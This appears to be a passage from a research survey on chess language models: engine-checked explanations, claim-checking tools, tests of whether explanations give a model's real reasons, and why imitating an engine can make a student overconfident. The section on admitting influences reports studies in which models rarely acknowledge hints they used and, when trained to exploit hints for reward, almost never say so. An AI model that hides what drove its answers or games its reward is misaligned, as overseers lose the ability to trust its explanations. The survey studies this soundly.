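In step 5, Qwen must choose by minimax, recommending the move whose child position has the lowest evaluation for the opponent. It may not override this rule, however persuasive the text about another move is, add chess knowledge, or correct the child explanations. Before the merge, the program cuts each child's main line just before the first illegal move or mistake. After the merge, the program replaces the numerical evaluation with Stockfish's without changing the surrounding text.

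### One correction, step by step

The paper includes an explanation by the finished model that can illustrate the loop. It is White's turn. White has pawns on d4 and e3, a knight on c3 and bishops on d3 and f2, and Black has knights on f6 and f8. Suppose that an early version of the model wants to push the e-pawn to e4, and also lists a3 and queen to c2 as promising moves. That early version is invented, but the evaluations below come from the finished model's text:

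| White's move | Evaluation for Black | Evaluation for White | White's winning chance (Lichess formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to e4 | +0.32 | −0.32 | 47.1% |
| Pawn to a3 | about 0.00 | about 0.00 | 50.0% |
| Queen to c2 | −0.54 | +0.54 | 55.0% |

Moving the queen to c2 leaves Black worst off, so Qwen has to recommend it. The new main line therefore begins with that move instead of e4. The argument against e4 comes from its child explanation, in which Black exchanges pawns on e4 and brings a knight to g4, where it attacks the bishop on f2. If Stockfish also rates the queen move higher, the new explanation is added to the training data. The next version of the model learns to recommend the queen move immediately and to give the knight on g4 as the reason for rejecting e4.

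In this case Stockfish did not have to suggest a move. If the model's three candidates had all been as bad as e4, which loses 7.9 points, Stockfish would have suggested one under the five-point limit but not under the ten-point limit.

The finished model's text also contains a mistake unrelated to the choice of move. It describes the black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", but Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

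Suppose the same sentence appears in a child explanation during training. The recommended moves are legal and good, so the explanation passes step 4. Qwen may drop the sentence to save space, but it is instructed not to correct the chess. Step 6 compares only moves. If the sentence is still there after the merging, the next version of the model trains on it.

| Part of the explanation | Check before retraining |
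|---|---|
| Recommended move | Stockfish compares it with the old recommendation |
| Main line | The program removes illegal moves, mistakes and whatever follows them |
| Numerical evaluation | Stockfish's number replaces it |
| Words such as "modest advantage" | None |
| Side variations in the prose | No separate check |
| Motifs, plans and reasons | None |

The false sentence about the knight is surprising because the model had learned to answer questions about piece positions almost perfectly. Evidently, being able to answer direct questions does not prevent errors in a long explanation, where the model is not asked about each piece.

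### Stronger moves, weaker reasons

QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346 and 2539, fell to 2434, and then rose to 2559 and 2697. Each model played only 32 games, so the margin of error is roughly 150 points either way. The one decline and the small difference between QUEEN and the median grandmaster may therefore be due to chance, but the overall gain of 915 points is far too large to be explained that way.

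Bhaskar and colleagues also tested the recommended moves and main lines for mistakes, using 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the explanations themselves. One of its scores, conceptual coherence, rates from 1 to 5 whether the statements about motifs and patterns are true and make sense.

| Model | Rating | Sound first move, puzzles | Sound main line, puzzles | Sound first move, ordinary positions | Conceptual coherence |
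|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 73.6% | 2.94 |
| C1 | Lost every game | 43.2% | – | 38.8% | 2.16 |

QUEEN is clearly the best at choosing a move, but it leads Gemini by only about two points on complete lines, which could be chance. In nearly a quarter of the puzzles, QUEEN finds a sound first move but makes a mistake later in the line that is supposed to justify it. C1 does even worse in ordinary positions than in puzzles, while all the other models do better in ordinary positions. This is further evidence that learning from puzzles prepares a model poorly for games.

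Under the scoring instructions, a 3 for conceptual coherence means that an explanation contains serious false motifs but its overall verdict still holds, and a 2 means that most of its motifs are false. QUEEN's average of 2.76 therefore indicates frequent errors, and is below that of Luna, a model rated 875 points lower. QUEEN did much better on structural coherence, which concerns the variations it discusses, scoring 3.51 against 3.55 for Gemini and 3.51 for Sol. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that QUEEN's prose is comparable to that of the leading models, which is true of the variations but not of the motifs. They acknowledge that false motifs can pass through the merging step, and that the loop cannot teach the model to describe patterns it has never seen described.

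Sol is not a neutral judge, because it gave its own explanations the highest conceptual score and also wrote QUEEN's first training texts. Sol received Stockfish's best lines for each position but had no program for checking statements about the pieces. QUEEN's low score is still credible, because the sample text contains errors that anyone can verify.

Two ablations show how much the first stages matter. Both measure the model before the seven rounds of correction.

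| Version | Rating | Sound first move, puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without Leela, with the position as text | 514 | 9.7% |
| With Leela, without the question curriculum | 514 | 1.3% |

The method assigns a rating of 514 to any model that loses all 32 games, so the model's true strength could be lower. Leela's output doesn't help the language model until training on the questions teaches the model to read it.

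In another experiment, a program replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as the writer of the first explanations. It filled in templates with features from Stockfish's old scoring formula, typically writing that a knight move brings the piece to the centre and leaves a pawn undefended. It also included plausible human mistakes, which it took from a network that imitates weak players. This version started at 2115, compared with 1782 for the GPT-5.6 Sol version, and after three rounds of the loop it led by 2497 to 2346. These figures measure only playing strength, so they don't show whether prose that starts from calculated features stays more accurate.

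Bhaskar and colleagues also considered whether QUEEN merely copies Leela's move and then writes an explanation to fit it. They picked 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. QUEEN chose Leela's top move in 46.2% of them and a move outside Leela's top five in 14.7%. QUEEN is therefore not a perfect copy, but an imperfect copy would also differ from Leela often when several moves are almost equally good. Finding out whether the written reasons produced the move requires a different kind of test.

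### Checking the sentences

*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for checking chess commentary. A language model splits the commentary into single claims, then tests each claim using a set of more than 15 chess tools. These tools can list the squares a piece attacks, play out a variation or get an evaluation from Stockfish.

One of their examples is a comment claiming that queen to e4 centralises the queen, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares to invade along the e-file. The tools confirm that the queen has moved from b1 to e4, so the first claim passes. Checking only the move would have missed the errors in the other two claims. The second is false because the queen does not attack b4 from e4, and the third fails because a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

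Hebbar and colleagues tested several leading models from earlier in 2026 on 325 moves. Each model wrote its commentary once from its own knowledge and once with access to the tools.

| Model | False claims without tools | False claims with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% |

Tools made an even larger difference to the overall verdict on a move. Without them, the models rarely recognised bad moves. On a measure that combines missed mistakes and false alarms, GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 out of 100 without tools and 97.6 with them. That improvement mostly shows that the model can repeat Stockfish's verdict. Accurate commentary was also incomplete, with even the best models mentioning only about 58% of the ideas that human experts considered important.

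A language model that judges commentary without such tools can miss most of these errors. Hebbar and colleagues examined Kim and colleagues' automatic judge, which receives the engine's evaluation but does not check individual claims. It gave a relevance score of at least four out of five to 33.5% of the 451 commentaries in which at least half the claims were false. Among the commentaries GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, the judge gave such a score to 96.9% of the badly flawed ones, the same share as for all of them.

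The tool-based check also makes errors, because a language model still has to choose the tools and interpret the results. Four experienced players identified 29 claims as definitely false. The check missed 21% of these when it used tools and 48% when it didn't use them. In a sample of 50 claims, the players agreed with 83–94% of the check's rejections but only 14–57% of its approvals, so the true share of false claims may be higher than the table shows.

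Training can teach a model to write fewer false claims. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to write commentary. When they first taught it to find Stockfish's best move, predict the board after a move and name legal moves, the share of false claims fell from 39.0% to 23.2%. This training resembles QUEEN's question curriculum, and both leave many errors in the prose.

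A claim checker could run between merging and retraining in QUEEN's loop. It would probably catch a false statement about where a knight started, or a claimed fork that attacks only one piece, but it would have much more trouble with the same text's description of Black's pieces as "well-placed". Hebbar and colleagues exclude purely strategic claims like this one from their accuracy figures because no tool can verify them.

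## Do engine-checked explanations give the real reasons for a move?

Nobody has shown that engine-checked explanations give a language model's real reasons for choosing a move. An engine can confirm that a move is good and that a variation works, but not why the model chose the move. The evidence comes from chess, from a simpler board game and from multiple-choice questions, and most of it concerns models that never trained on engine-checked explanations.

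### Good moves, fitting explanations and faithful ones

In one puzzle that Cui and colleagues gave students, White's best move is to capture a knight on d5 with the queen. Black's queen can recapture, but White then forks the king and queen with a knight on c7, wins the queen back and ends up a knight ahead. OpenAI's o3 received these moves from Stockfish and wrote a description for the students. It got the fork right but described the capture of the knight as "grabbing the d-pawn".

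| Property | In this puzzle | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The move is good | Yes, White wins a knight | An engine compares it with the alternatives |
| The explanation fits the move | Mostly: the fork is why the capture works, but the captured piece is not a pawn | Tools check each claim, or a player follows the advice |
| The explanation is faithful | No: Stockfish's search produced the move, and o3 received it ready-made | Researchers change what the model reads or writes and see whether the move changes |

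A faithful explanation gives the reasons that produced the decision. An engine directly tests only whether the move is good. It can help to test whether the explanation fits the move by evaluating a variation, but something else has to turn the explanation's sentences into variations first. For example, o3 wrote that if Black defends the queen instead of capturing, White takes it and comes out "a full queen ahead". That looks wrong, because Black could then recapture.

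A model's explanations can also become more accurate without its moves getting better. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), reinforcement learning cut a small model's false claims of checkmate from 28 to zero, while the share of positions in which it chose Stockfish's move stayed at 9–10%.

A program can check whether an explanation is at least internally consistent. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) measures how often a chess model's final move is the one its analysis gave the highest winning chance. But a model could pass this test by choosing a move first and then writing numbers to match.

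Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect that their model trained on single best moves did something similar, rationalising a move it had "already decided". Their model trained on whole lines gave answers that mostly matched the analysis, but this does not show that the analysis produced the move.

### Recovering the move from the explanation

An explanation that gives the reasons for a move should help a reader work out which move it is about. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, turned this idea into a test called move recoverability:

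1. A language model chooses a move in an endgame puzzle and explains it. The main results use GPT-4.1-mini and 200 Lichess puzzles.
2. A program removes the names of moves from the explanation.
3. Another model, the decoder, receives the position and the masked explanation and tries to name the move.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote a brief explanation, a calculation and a teaching explanation for each puzzle. The ranges in the table cover these three styles.

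| Decoder | Recovered the model's own move | Recovered the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38–40% | 6–9% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 7–8% | 1–3% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) | 6–10% | 1–2% |

The low figures for the correct move are unsurprising. GPT-4.1-mini chose the correct move only 8% of the time and a legal move only 51% of the time, and when it chose a wrong move, a clear explanation of its choice would point to that move instead of the correct one.

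The 38–40% is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini was decoding its own explanations there, and it might often have chosen the same move from the position alone. Parfenova tested that possibility only with the other two decoders, on 50 of the puzzles:

| What the decoder received | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
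| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked explanations added only one to three percentage points, which could be due to chance. With the move names left in, the decoders could mostly read the answer directly from the text. Both decoders are weak at chess, and with masked explanations they failed to return a readable move more than half the time, so a stronger decoder might recover more. The standard masking left clues such as the word "promotion" in 57% of the explanations that Parfenova audited, and a stricter version may have removed genuine reasons along with the clues.

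Recoverability is only a proxy for faithfulness, because an explanation invented afterwards could identify the move perfectly, and an honest report that the move looked familiar would not identify it at all. Low recoverability does show that, without the move names, the text gives little reason to prefer this move to the others.

Even so, plausible chess language can lead a model away from a good move when it has nothing to do with the position. Parfenova had another Qwen model rank every legal move in the 50 puzzles, with and without an explanation. A masked explanation of the right puzzle did not reliably change the rank of the correct move. A brief explanation of a different puzzle reduced the share of puzzles with the correct move in the top three from 42% to 26%, and a calculation from a different puzzle reduced it from 40% to 22%. With teaching explanations of a different puzzle, the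 share fell from 36% to 30%, which could be chance.

Chess vocabulary was also a poor sign of good moves. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini's explanations often mentioned a typical theme such as promotion or the opposition (a standoff between the kings). The decoder recovered the move from 55% of explanations with such a theme and 26% of those without one, but the moves themselves were correct only 14% and 11% of the time, respectively. In rook endings, explanations with a typical theme were easier to decode but accompanied slightly fewer correct moves. In a separate pawn ending, a model found the correct move, pawn to h4, but wrongly explained that it "initiates a winning plan" when White can only draw.

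None of these models trained on engine-checked explanations, so the results are only indirect evidence about QUEEN and C1. The main reason to expect the same weakness is that an engine filter rewards a text for containing a good move, even if the rest of the text does little to support it. But QUEEN learns from texts that compare several moves by their consequences, which might make its choice easier to recover. Researchers could find out by masking QUEEN's explanations and running the same test. QUEEN sometimes disagrees with Leela, but this does not show that its explanations give its real reasons, since a model can choose a move independently and still misreport why.

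### Removing parts of the reasoning

A more direct test of faithfulness is to delete part of a model's reasoning and see whether the model still chooses the same move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with four-in-a-row, played on a board of four rows and nine columns. They avoided chess because models may remember chess positions from their training text.

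The researchers labelled each paragraph of the reasoning by the move it discussed and how far ahead it looked. Then they removed some paragraphs and had the model choose a move again using only the remaining paragraphs. The table gives the results for three models.

| Paragraphs removed | Move changed |
|---|---|
| The conclusion | 0.0–2.1% |
| The conclusion and the longest analysis of a rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
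| The conclusion and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
| The conclusion and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |

The written analysis affects which move a model chooses. But two of the three models still chose the same move more than 60% of the time after all the analysis of that move was deleted. Deleting only the parts about positions several moves ahead had almost no effect on the choice.

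Deleting the deeper analysis may leave its conclusion in place, because a short paragraph about a move may state a verdict that the model reached through that analysis. However, Chen and colleagues have separate evidence that the models ignore the deeper analysis. They built two formulas to predict the models' moves. One scored the position immediately after each candidate move, and the other carried scores back from deeper positions. The first, simpler formula predicted better for every model. When only one formula predicted the move correctly, it was the simpler one in 1,236 cases and the other in 512.

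If chess models work the same way, an engine may confirm every move of a long variation in an explanation even though the model would have chosen the same move without the variation. Nobody has yet shown this for a model trained on engine-checked explanations.

### Do models admit what influenced them?

Outside chess, researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with the hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

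*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions about science and other academic subjects. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied with the type of hint and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. The rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The range is still wide enough to show that low rates are not inevitable.

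Readers who see only the final answer learn much less about the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained words related to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Even the higher figure may overstate how often models disclose a hint's influence, because a text can mention a hint without admitting that it changed the answer. A chess explanation written for a learner is closer to a final answer than to private reasoning.

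Young also cites the Anthropic researchers' finding that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints to earn more reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Rewards for correct answers did not encourage the models to disclose how they reached them. An engine reward for a good move has the same limitation.

Gemini had the solution but wrote C1's training texts as if it didn't, so the texts are unfaithful accounts of what Gemini did. But C1 writes its analysis before its move, so the analysis could still influence which move it chooses.

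### Verbalization debt

A model might not be able to put all of its real reasons for a move into words. Harini and colleagues measured a related loss by comparing LLAMIA with its text-only version. Both receive a short text with Leela's preferred moves, their probabilities and their scores, but LLAMIA also receives 32 vectors, or lists of numbers, derived from Leela's internal state. The difference in performance, called the verbalization debt, measures what is lost when the engine's state is passed on in words instead of vectors.

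In the table, the first number in each pair is for the version with words only and the second is for the version with vectors. All scores are multiplied by 100.

| Task and measure | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the move of a human with a given rating (share correct) | 41, 50 | 44, 52 | 45, 53 |
| The same in unusual games (share correct) | 34, 43 | 37, 46 | 39, 49 |
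| Rank puzzles by difficulty (correlation) | 38, 58 | 42, 65 | 45, 71 |
| Rank puzzles by users' votes (correlation) | 5, 38 | 7, 45 | 8, 52 |
| Explain a player's move (overlap with human comments) | 25.7, 36.0 | 29.4, 42.1 | 33.2, 45.8 |
| Comment on a whole game (GPT-4o's score) | 23, 52 | 34, 66 | 40, 75 |

The unusual games involve grandmasters, time trouble or a large difference in rating. Larger models did better with either kind of input, but on every task the smallest model with vectors still beat the largest one with words only. The paper's detailed tables give somewhat different figures for the version with vectors, including 57 instead of 49 for the largest model in unusual games, but none of these differences reverses a comparison.

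The extra information in the vectors seems to explain why the model performs better with them than with words alone. Replacing some of the vectors with vectors from other positions lowered performance towards that of the words-only version. Removing the text and keeping the vectors made almost no difference.

The two versions also learned to use Leela differently. With words only, the model adopted Leela's first choice in 62–76% of cases, depending on the task. With vectors, when writing commentary, it most often tried a hypothetical move, consulted Leela again and compared the two positions. A comment written after such a comparison has a better chance of giving a real reason, though the researchers did not test this.

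It is unclear how much of the gap is due to language itself. The text was only about 150 tokens long and listed moves and numbers, so a fuller description of the position might have narrowed it. GPT-4o's scores also served as the training reward for commentary, so the models may have learned to write what GPT-4o scores highly.

The debt also measures how much information fails to reach the language model, whereas an explanation has to convey information to a reader. Still, if a short text leaves out so much of what Leela's network has computed, a short explanation probably does too. QUEEN depends heavily on Leela's internal state, so its explanations may be incomplete even when everything in them is true.

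### Does the advice help a player?

Cui and colleagues test explanations by their usefulness. They call a description faithful if a player can recover the engine's strategy from it, which is a different matter from whether it reports how anyone found the move. Their test works as follows:

1. The player reads the description and makes a move.
2. Stockfish picks up to three strong replies for the opponent.
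3. The player answers each reply, and Stockfish scores the resulting positions.
4. The puzzle continues from the reply that the player handled worst.
5. At the end, the Lichess formula converts Stockfish's score into a winning chance.

This exposes advice that works only if the opponent plays the expected move. The weaker model gpt-oss-120b benefited from o3's descriptions even more than o3 did, going from an average winning chance of 20% to 58%. Of the 30 students, 25 reported a Chess.com rating:

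| Rating | No help | Book's explanation | o3's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| 801–1300 | 46% | 56% | 55% |
| 1301–2000 | 55% | 62% | 58% |

Perfect play would have scored 72%. Every group improved with either kind of explanation, but the groups were small and individual results varied widely, so the differences between the book and o3 may be due to chance.

Asking a model to criticise and revise its own description had mixed results. Revision raised o3's winning chance from 81% to 85% when o3 followed its own descriptions, but lowered it from 80% to 68% when o3 followed those of gpt-oss-120b. In one puzzle, capturing a rook with the king leaves Black with a large advantage. The first description by gpt-oss-120b recommended the capture and correctly said Black would be better. After three rounds of revision, the description still recommended the capture but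 called the game "essentially lost".

The students had the explanation in front of them while they solved the puzzle it described. The study therefore shows that they could use the advice, but not that they learned anything they could apply to other puzzles.

### When a rationalisation is good enough

A chess teacher might reply that faithfulness does not matter much, because the fork on c7 wins the queen back whether o3 discovered it or copied it from Stockfish. Chess writers usually know the solution before they explain it, and the book's explanations helped the students.

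A checked explanation is a good answer when a learner wants to know why a move works. Tools can verify a fork, and a test like Cui and colleagues' can show whether the advice leaves out an important reply. With a claim such as "Black's pieces are well-placed", the learner has to rely more on the writer's judgement, so it matters whether the writer judged the position or only wrote a sentence to support a given move.

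A correct explanation is not enough to predict or correct the model's behaviour. Suppose a model captures on d5 because the position resembles others in its training data, then correctly explains that the capture works because of a fork. In a similar position where the fork fails, it may capture again. A developer who believed the fork was the model's reason would expect it not to. Training the model to explain forks better might not change its move either.

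A rationalisation is also not a good model of how to find a move. Parfenova recorded three people solving pawn endings aloud and discussing them after seeing the solution. They averaged 560 words before seeing the solution and 210 afterwards, and their use of conditional expressions such as "if" or "then" fell from about five per 100 words to about three. The earlier recordings include moves they rejected and doubts about whether a plan worked.

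Models' explanations rarely include such detours. In a comparison that also covered public chess commentary, Parfenova found hedging words nearly three times as often in the human transcripts as in the models' explanations. Part of the difference surely comes from comparing speech with writing. But a writer who starts with the answer has no dead ends to report, so a learner may think the move was easy to find.

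## Why can a better-informed teacher make a student overconfident?

A student that learns to copy a teacher's statements also learns to sound as sure as the teacher, without gaining the knowledge that made the teacher sure. Whether this makes the student overconfident depends on what it predicts, how the training loss scores its predictions, and what extra information researchers give the teacher. The evidence in this section comes mainly from mathematical arguments and simple games, with one experiment on mathematics problems.

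### Guessing the missing facts

In 2021, the AI researcher Leo Gao described the problem for language models that imitate human demonstrations. Suppose a writer knows a fact h that the model cannot see. The model learns to give each text x this probability:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h)

The sum runs over every version of the fact. P(h) is the probability of a version given the model's input, and P(x | h) is the probability that a writer who knew that version would write x. Drawing a text from P(x) is equivalent to picking a version at random from P(h) and then writing what someone who had seen it would write. So the model in effect guesses the missing fact and then writes as confidently as someone who had seen it.

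Suppose a commentator checks every kingside attack with an engine and then writes either "the attack wins by force" or "the attack fails". Among positions that look alike to the student, the attack works 70% of the time, so the student learns to write the first sentence in 70% of them and the second in 30%. Those frequencies are right, but each sentence expresses complete certainty, and the student's choice between them is unrelated to whether the particular attack works. The student is therefore right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, and its expressed confidence exceeds its accuracy by 42 percentage points. If it always writes the more probable sentence, it is right 70% of the time and the gap is 30 points. It never writes "the attack probably works, but I could not calculate it to the end", because the commentator could check the engine and never needed to write that.

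The model also copies how often its demonstrators ask for information. Well-informed demonstrators rarely ask, so the model rarely asks either, even when it needs to. A model that knows more than its demonstrators will instead waste time looking up things it already knows. Developers can try to put every fact the model lacks in the prompt, but Gao points out that if they forget one, the model guesses it and the text gives no sign of the guess.

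### A teacher that only calculates better

Stockfish has no facts that are hidden from the student, who can see the whole board. Gao extends the argument to this case with an arithmetic example. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator that costs a little to use. A model that is worse at arithmetic copies this habit and makes mistakes, even though it sees the same sums.

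For an engine, h is the result of the search, and the position determines that result. But a student that cannot carry out the search has to treat many positions as alike, including some where the attack works and some where it fails. P(h) is the share of positions in such a group with result h.

A student can get better at calculation, but no amount of skill reveals a fact that is missing from its input. A larger network, or one that writes out some analysis, can tell more positions apart. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) proves a result only for missing facts: a student that cannot see the teacher's extra information can at best match the teacher's average over everything that information might be. Some loss always remains, equal to the mutual information between the teacher's next word and the extra information, which measures how much one tells about the other. The paper concludes that this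 loss does not arise with an ordinary external teacher that sees only what the student sees. Gao thinks something similar does arise for as long as the student cannot reproduce the teacher's calculation. The ChessBench students fit his view, since they saw the same boards as Stockfish and still played much worse.

### Treating a guess as evidence

A guess does more damage when the model later relies on it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert was told.

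The model works perfectly as an observer. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a 50% chance. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty and is right. The trouble starts when the model chooses a box itself. It picks one at random, and because the opened box always held the prize in the records, it again predicts the prize with certainty. Now it is right only half the time:

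P(prize | the expert opened box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The "do" notation comes from the theory of causation. It marks an action that somebody chose without knowing the hidden fact, so the action provides no evidence about that fact.

Ortega and colleagues point out that guessing the hidden fact at random and acting on the guess is Thompson sampling, a well-known strategy for learning by trial and error. It works if the agent learns only from the results of its actions. They simulated a game with five slot machines, where the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A model that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs, and in one of those it pulled the same machine 19 times out of 20. A model that learned only from the payouts was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

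Ortega and colleagues make the same point about text. A language model treats words it has generated as if a better-informed person had written them. So once a student has written "the attack wins by force", it continues as a commentator who had checked the attack would, and the rest of the explanation sounds just as sure. The effect is small when the visible information already reveals the hidden fact, as in a simple position.

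The proposed remedy has two parts. The expert names the action it would have taken at each point in the model's own attempt, and the model learns to predict what follows from its own actions. On-policy distillation resembles the first part because the teacher scores text the student wrote. It omits the second part when it also trains the student's confidence to match the teacher's confidence instead of the student's own results.

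### The imitation gap

The underlying problem is known in research on robots and game-playing agents as the imitation gap, the difference between a teacher's policy and the policy a student learns by copying it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that a student that imitates perfectly under the usual training loss learns the teacher's average policy over all the situations the student cannot tell apart.

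An average of good policies can be a terrible policy. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first has a code lock and a reward of 1 behind it. One of the other three, chosen at random each time, has a reward of 2, and the remaining two cost the agent 2 each. The teacher knows which door is best and opens it immediately. A student that copies the teacher opens one of the three unlocked doors at random:

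average reward = (2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −0.67

For a student who lacks the teacher's knowledge, the best plan is to work out the code by trial and error and collect 1 every time. The student can't learn this plan from the teacher, who never touches the lock. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the general point that an informed expert never demonstrates exploration, so the student has no exploration to imitate. In a maze experiment in *IGDrivSim* (2024), the expert always knew where the goal was, while the imitator saw it only from nearby. The imitator failed to learn the best policy for its limited view, which the researchers approximated separately with reinforcement learning.

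An engine never chooses a simple move to guard against errors in its own calculation, so a student that copies it never learns when to do so.

A student can sometimes successfully copy a teacher who has more information. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact test, based on a diagram of causes and effects, for whether the student can match the teacher. Even when a task fails the test, numerical details of the teacher's behaviour sometimes make imitation possible.

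### When the student's confidence can be right

The boxes example also shows that a model is correctly uncertain when it only forecasts what the expert will do and what will happen next. The same is true of a student that predicts engine scores, as long as it is trained with a proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. The Brier score and the logarithmic loss are both proper.

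Suppose Stockfish scores the attack as winning in 70% of the positions that look alike to the student, and the student forecasts this verdict with probability p. Its expected logarithmic loss is:

−0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

The slope is zero where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss, so training pushes the student towards calibration. The ChessBench students learned with a loss of this type over 128 bins. With enough training data and test positions similar to the training positions, their predicted distributions can therefore be calibrated as forecasts of Stockfish's evaluations, apart from a slight extra spread caused by the smoothed labels.

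A student can be calibrated about the engine's verdict without being calibrated about its own analysis or results. In a position where White can sacrifice a bishop, for example, the student might recognise the pattern and correctly give a 95% chance that Stockfish will score the sacrifice as winning, but find the right follow-up only 40% of the time. It would score 1.0 on average when it finds the follow-up and 0.1 when it doesn't.

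| What the confidence is about | Correct value | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish will score the sacrifice as winning | 95% | Run Stockfish |
| The student's follow-up is right | 40% | Check the student's moves with an engine |
| The student's own result | Expected score of 0.46 | Let the student play on |

All three can come out in words as "White is winning", although only the first justifies a confident tone.

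### A sacrifice the student cannot finish

The expected score in the last row is:

0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

Suppose the student could instead play a quiet move from which it scores 0.60 on average. The quiet move is the better choice for this student, although Stockfish prefers the sacrifice. If the student finds the follow-up with probability f, the sacrifice scores an average of f + 0.1 × (1 − f), which exceeds 0.60 only when f is above about 56%. A reward for matching Stockfish's move would still teach the student to sacrifice. If the student also adopts the engine's evaluation as its own expected score, it will expect nearly a full point but average less than half a point.

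*When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) proves that partly copying a teacher can make a student worse, even if the teacher is better overall. The paper's example has a safe route and a difficult one. In the version below, the student takes the difficult route 10% of the time and succeeds on it 10% of the time, while the teacher takes it 90% of the time and succeeds on it 90% of the time. Both succeed on the safe route 90% of the time. The table shows what happens as the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's in equal proportion at both steps, so that the student learns the follow-up as well as the choice of route.

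| Share of the way to the teacher | Takes the difficult route | Succeeds on the difficult route | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 10% | 18% | 18% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The student starts choosing the difficult route before it has the skill to follow it, and must get seven-eighths of the way to recover its original success rate. A small student may never get that far. Sabbaghi and colleagues also show that adding a reward for correct answers does not always prevent the decline, because the copying part of the loss can outweigh the reward.

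They recommend judging a teacher's action by its advantage for the student:

advantage = expected reward if the student takes the action and then continues by itself − expected reward if the student follows its own policy throughout

If the student currently chooses between the sacrifice and the quiet move with equal probability, it scores 0.53 on average. The sacrifice then has an advantage of 0.46 − 0.53 = −0.07, so training would make it less probable. For a stronger student that finds the follow-up 90% of the time, the sacrifice would be worth 0.91 and have a positive advantage, so a label that harms the weaker student can help this one.

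An experiment with mathematics problems suggests that such cases are common. Sabbaghi and colleagues took 512 solutions by a student model with 1.7 billion parameters and found the point in each where the student's predictions differed most from a stronger teacher's. They replaced the student's next token with the teacher's most probable one and let the student finish. The change turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%, a difference of about one solution. At random points, the same change helped in 6.9% of cases and harmed in 8.0%. Some of these reversals are probably noise, since changing any token can alter the rest of a long solution. The experiment measured correctness rather than confidence, but it showed that the stronger teacher's next token did not, on average, help a student that had to continue alone.

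### Forward and reverse KL

The choice of loss can make a student overconfident even when the teacher is right every time. Distillation methods usually minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) × log(q(a) / p(a))

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Forward KL puts the teacher's first and gives most weight to the outputs the teacher is likely to produce. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimises forward KL. Reverse KL, which is common in on-policy distillation, puts the student's first and gives most weight to what the student is likely to produce.

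Suppose a fact hidden from the student favours a certain move in 70% of cases and disfavours it in the rest. The teacher knows the fact and gives the move a probability of 0.98 when the fact favours it and 0.02 when it doesn't. The student sees the same input every time, so it must give the move a single probability p.

With forward KL, the part of the average loss that depends on p is:

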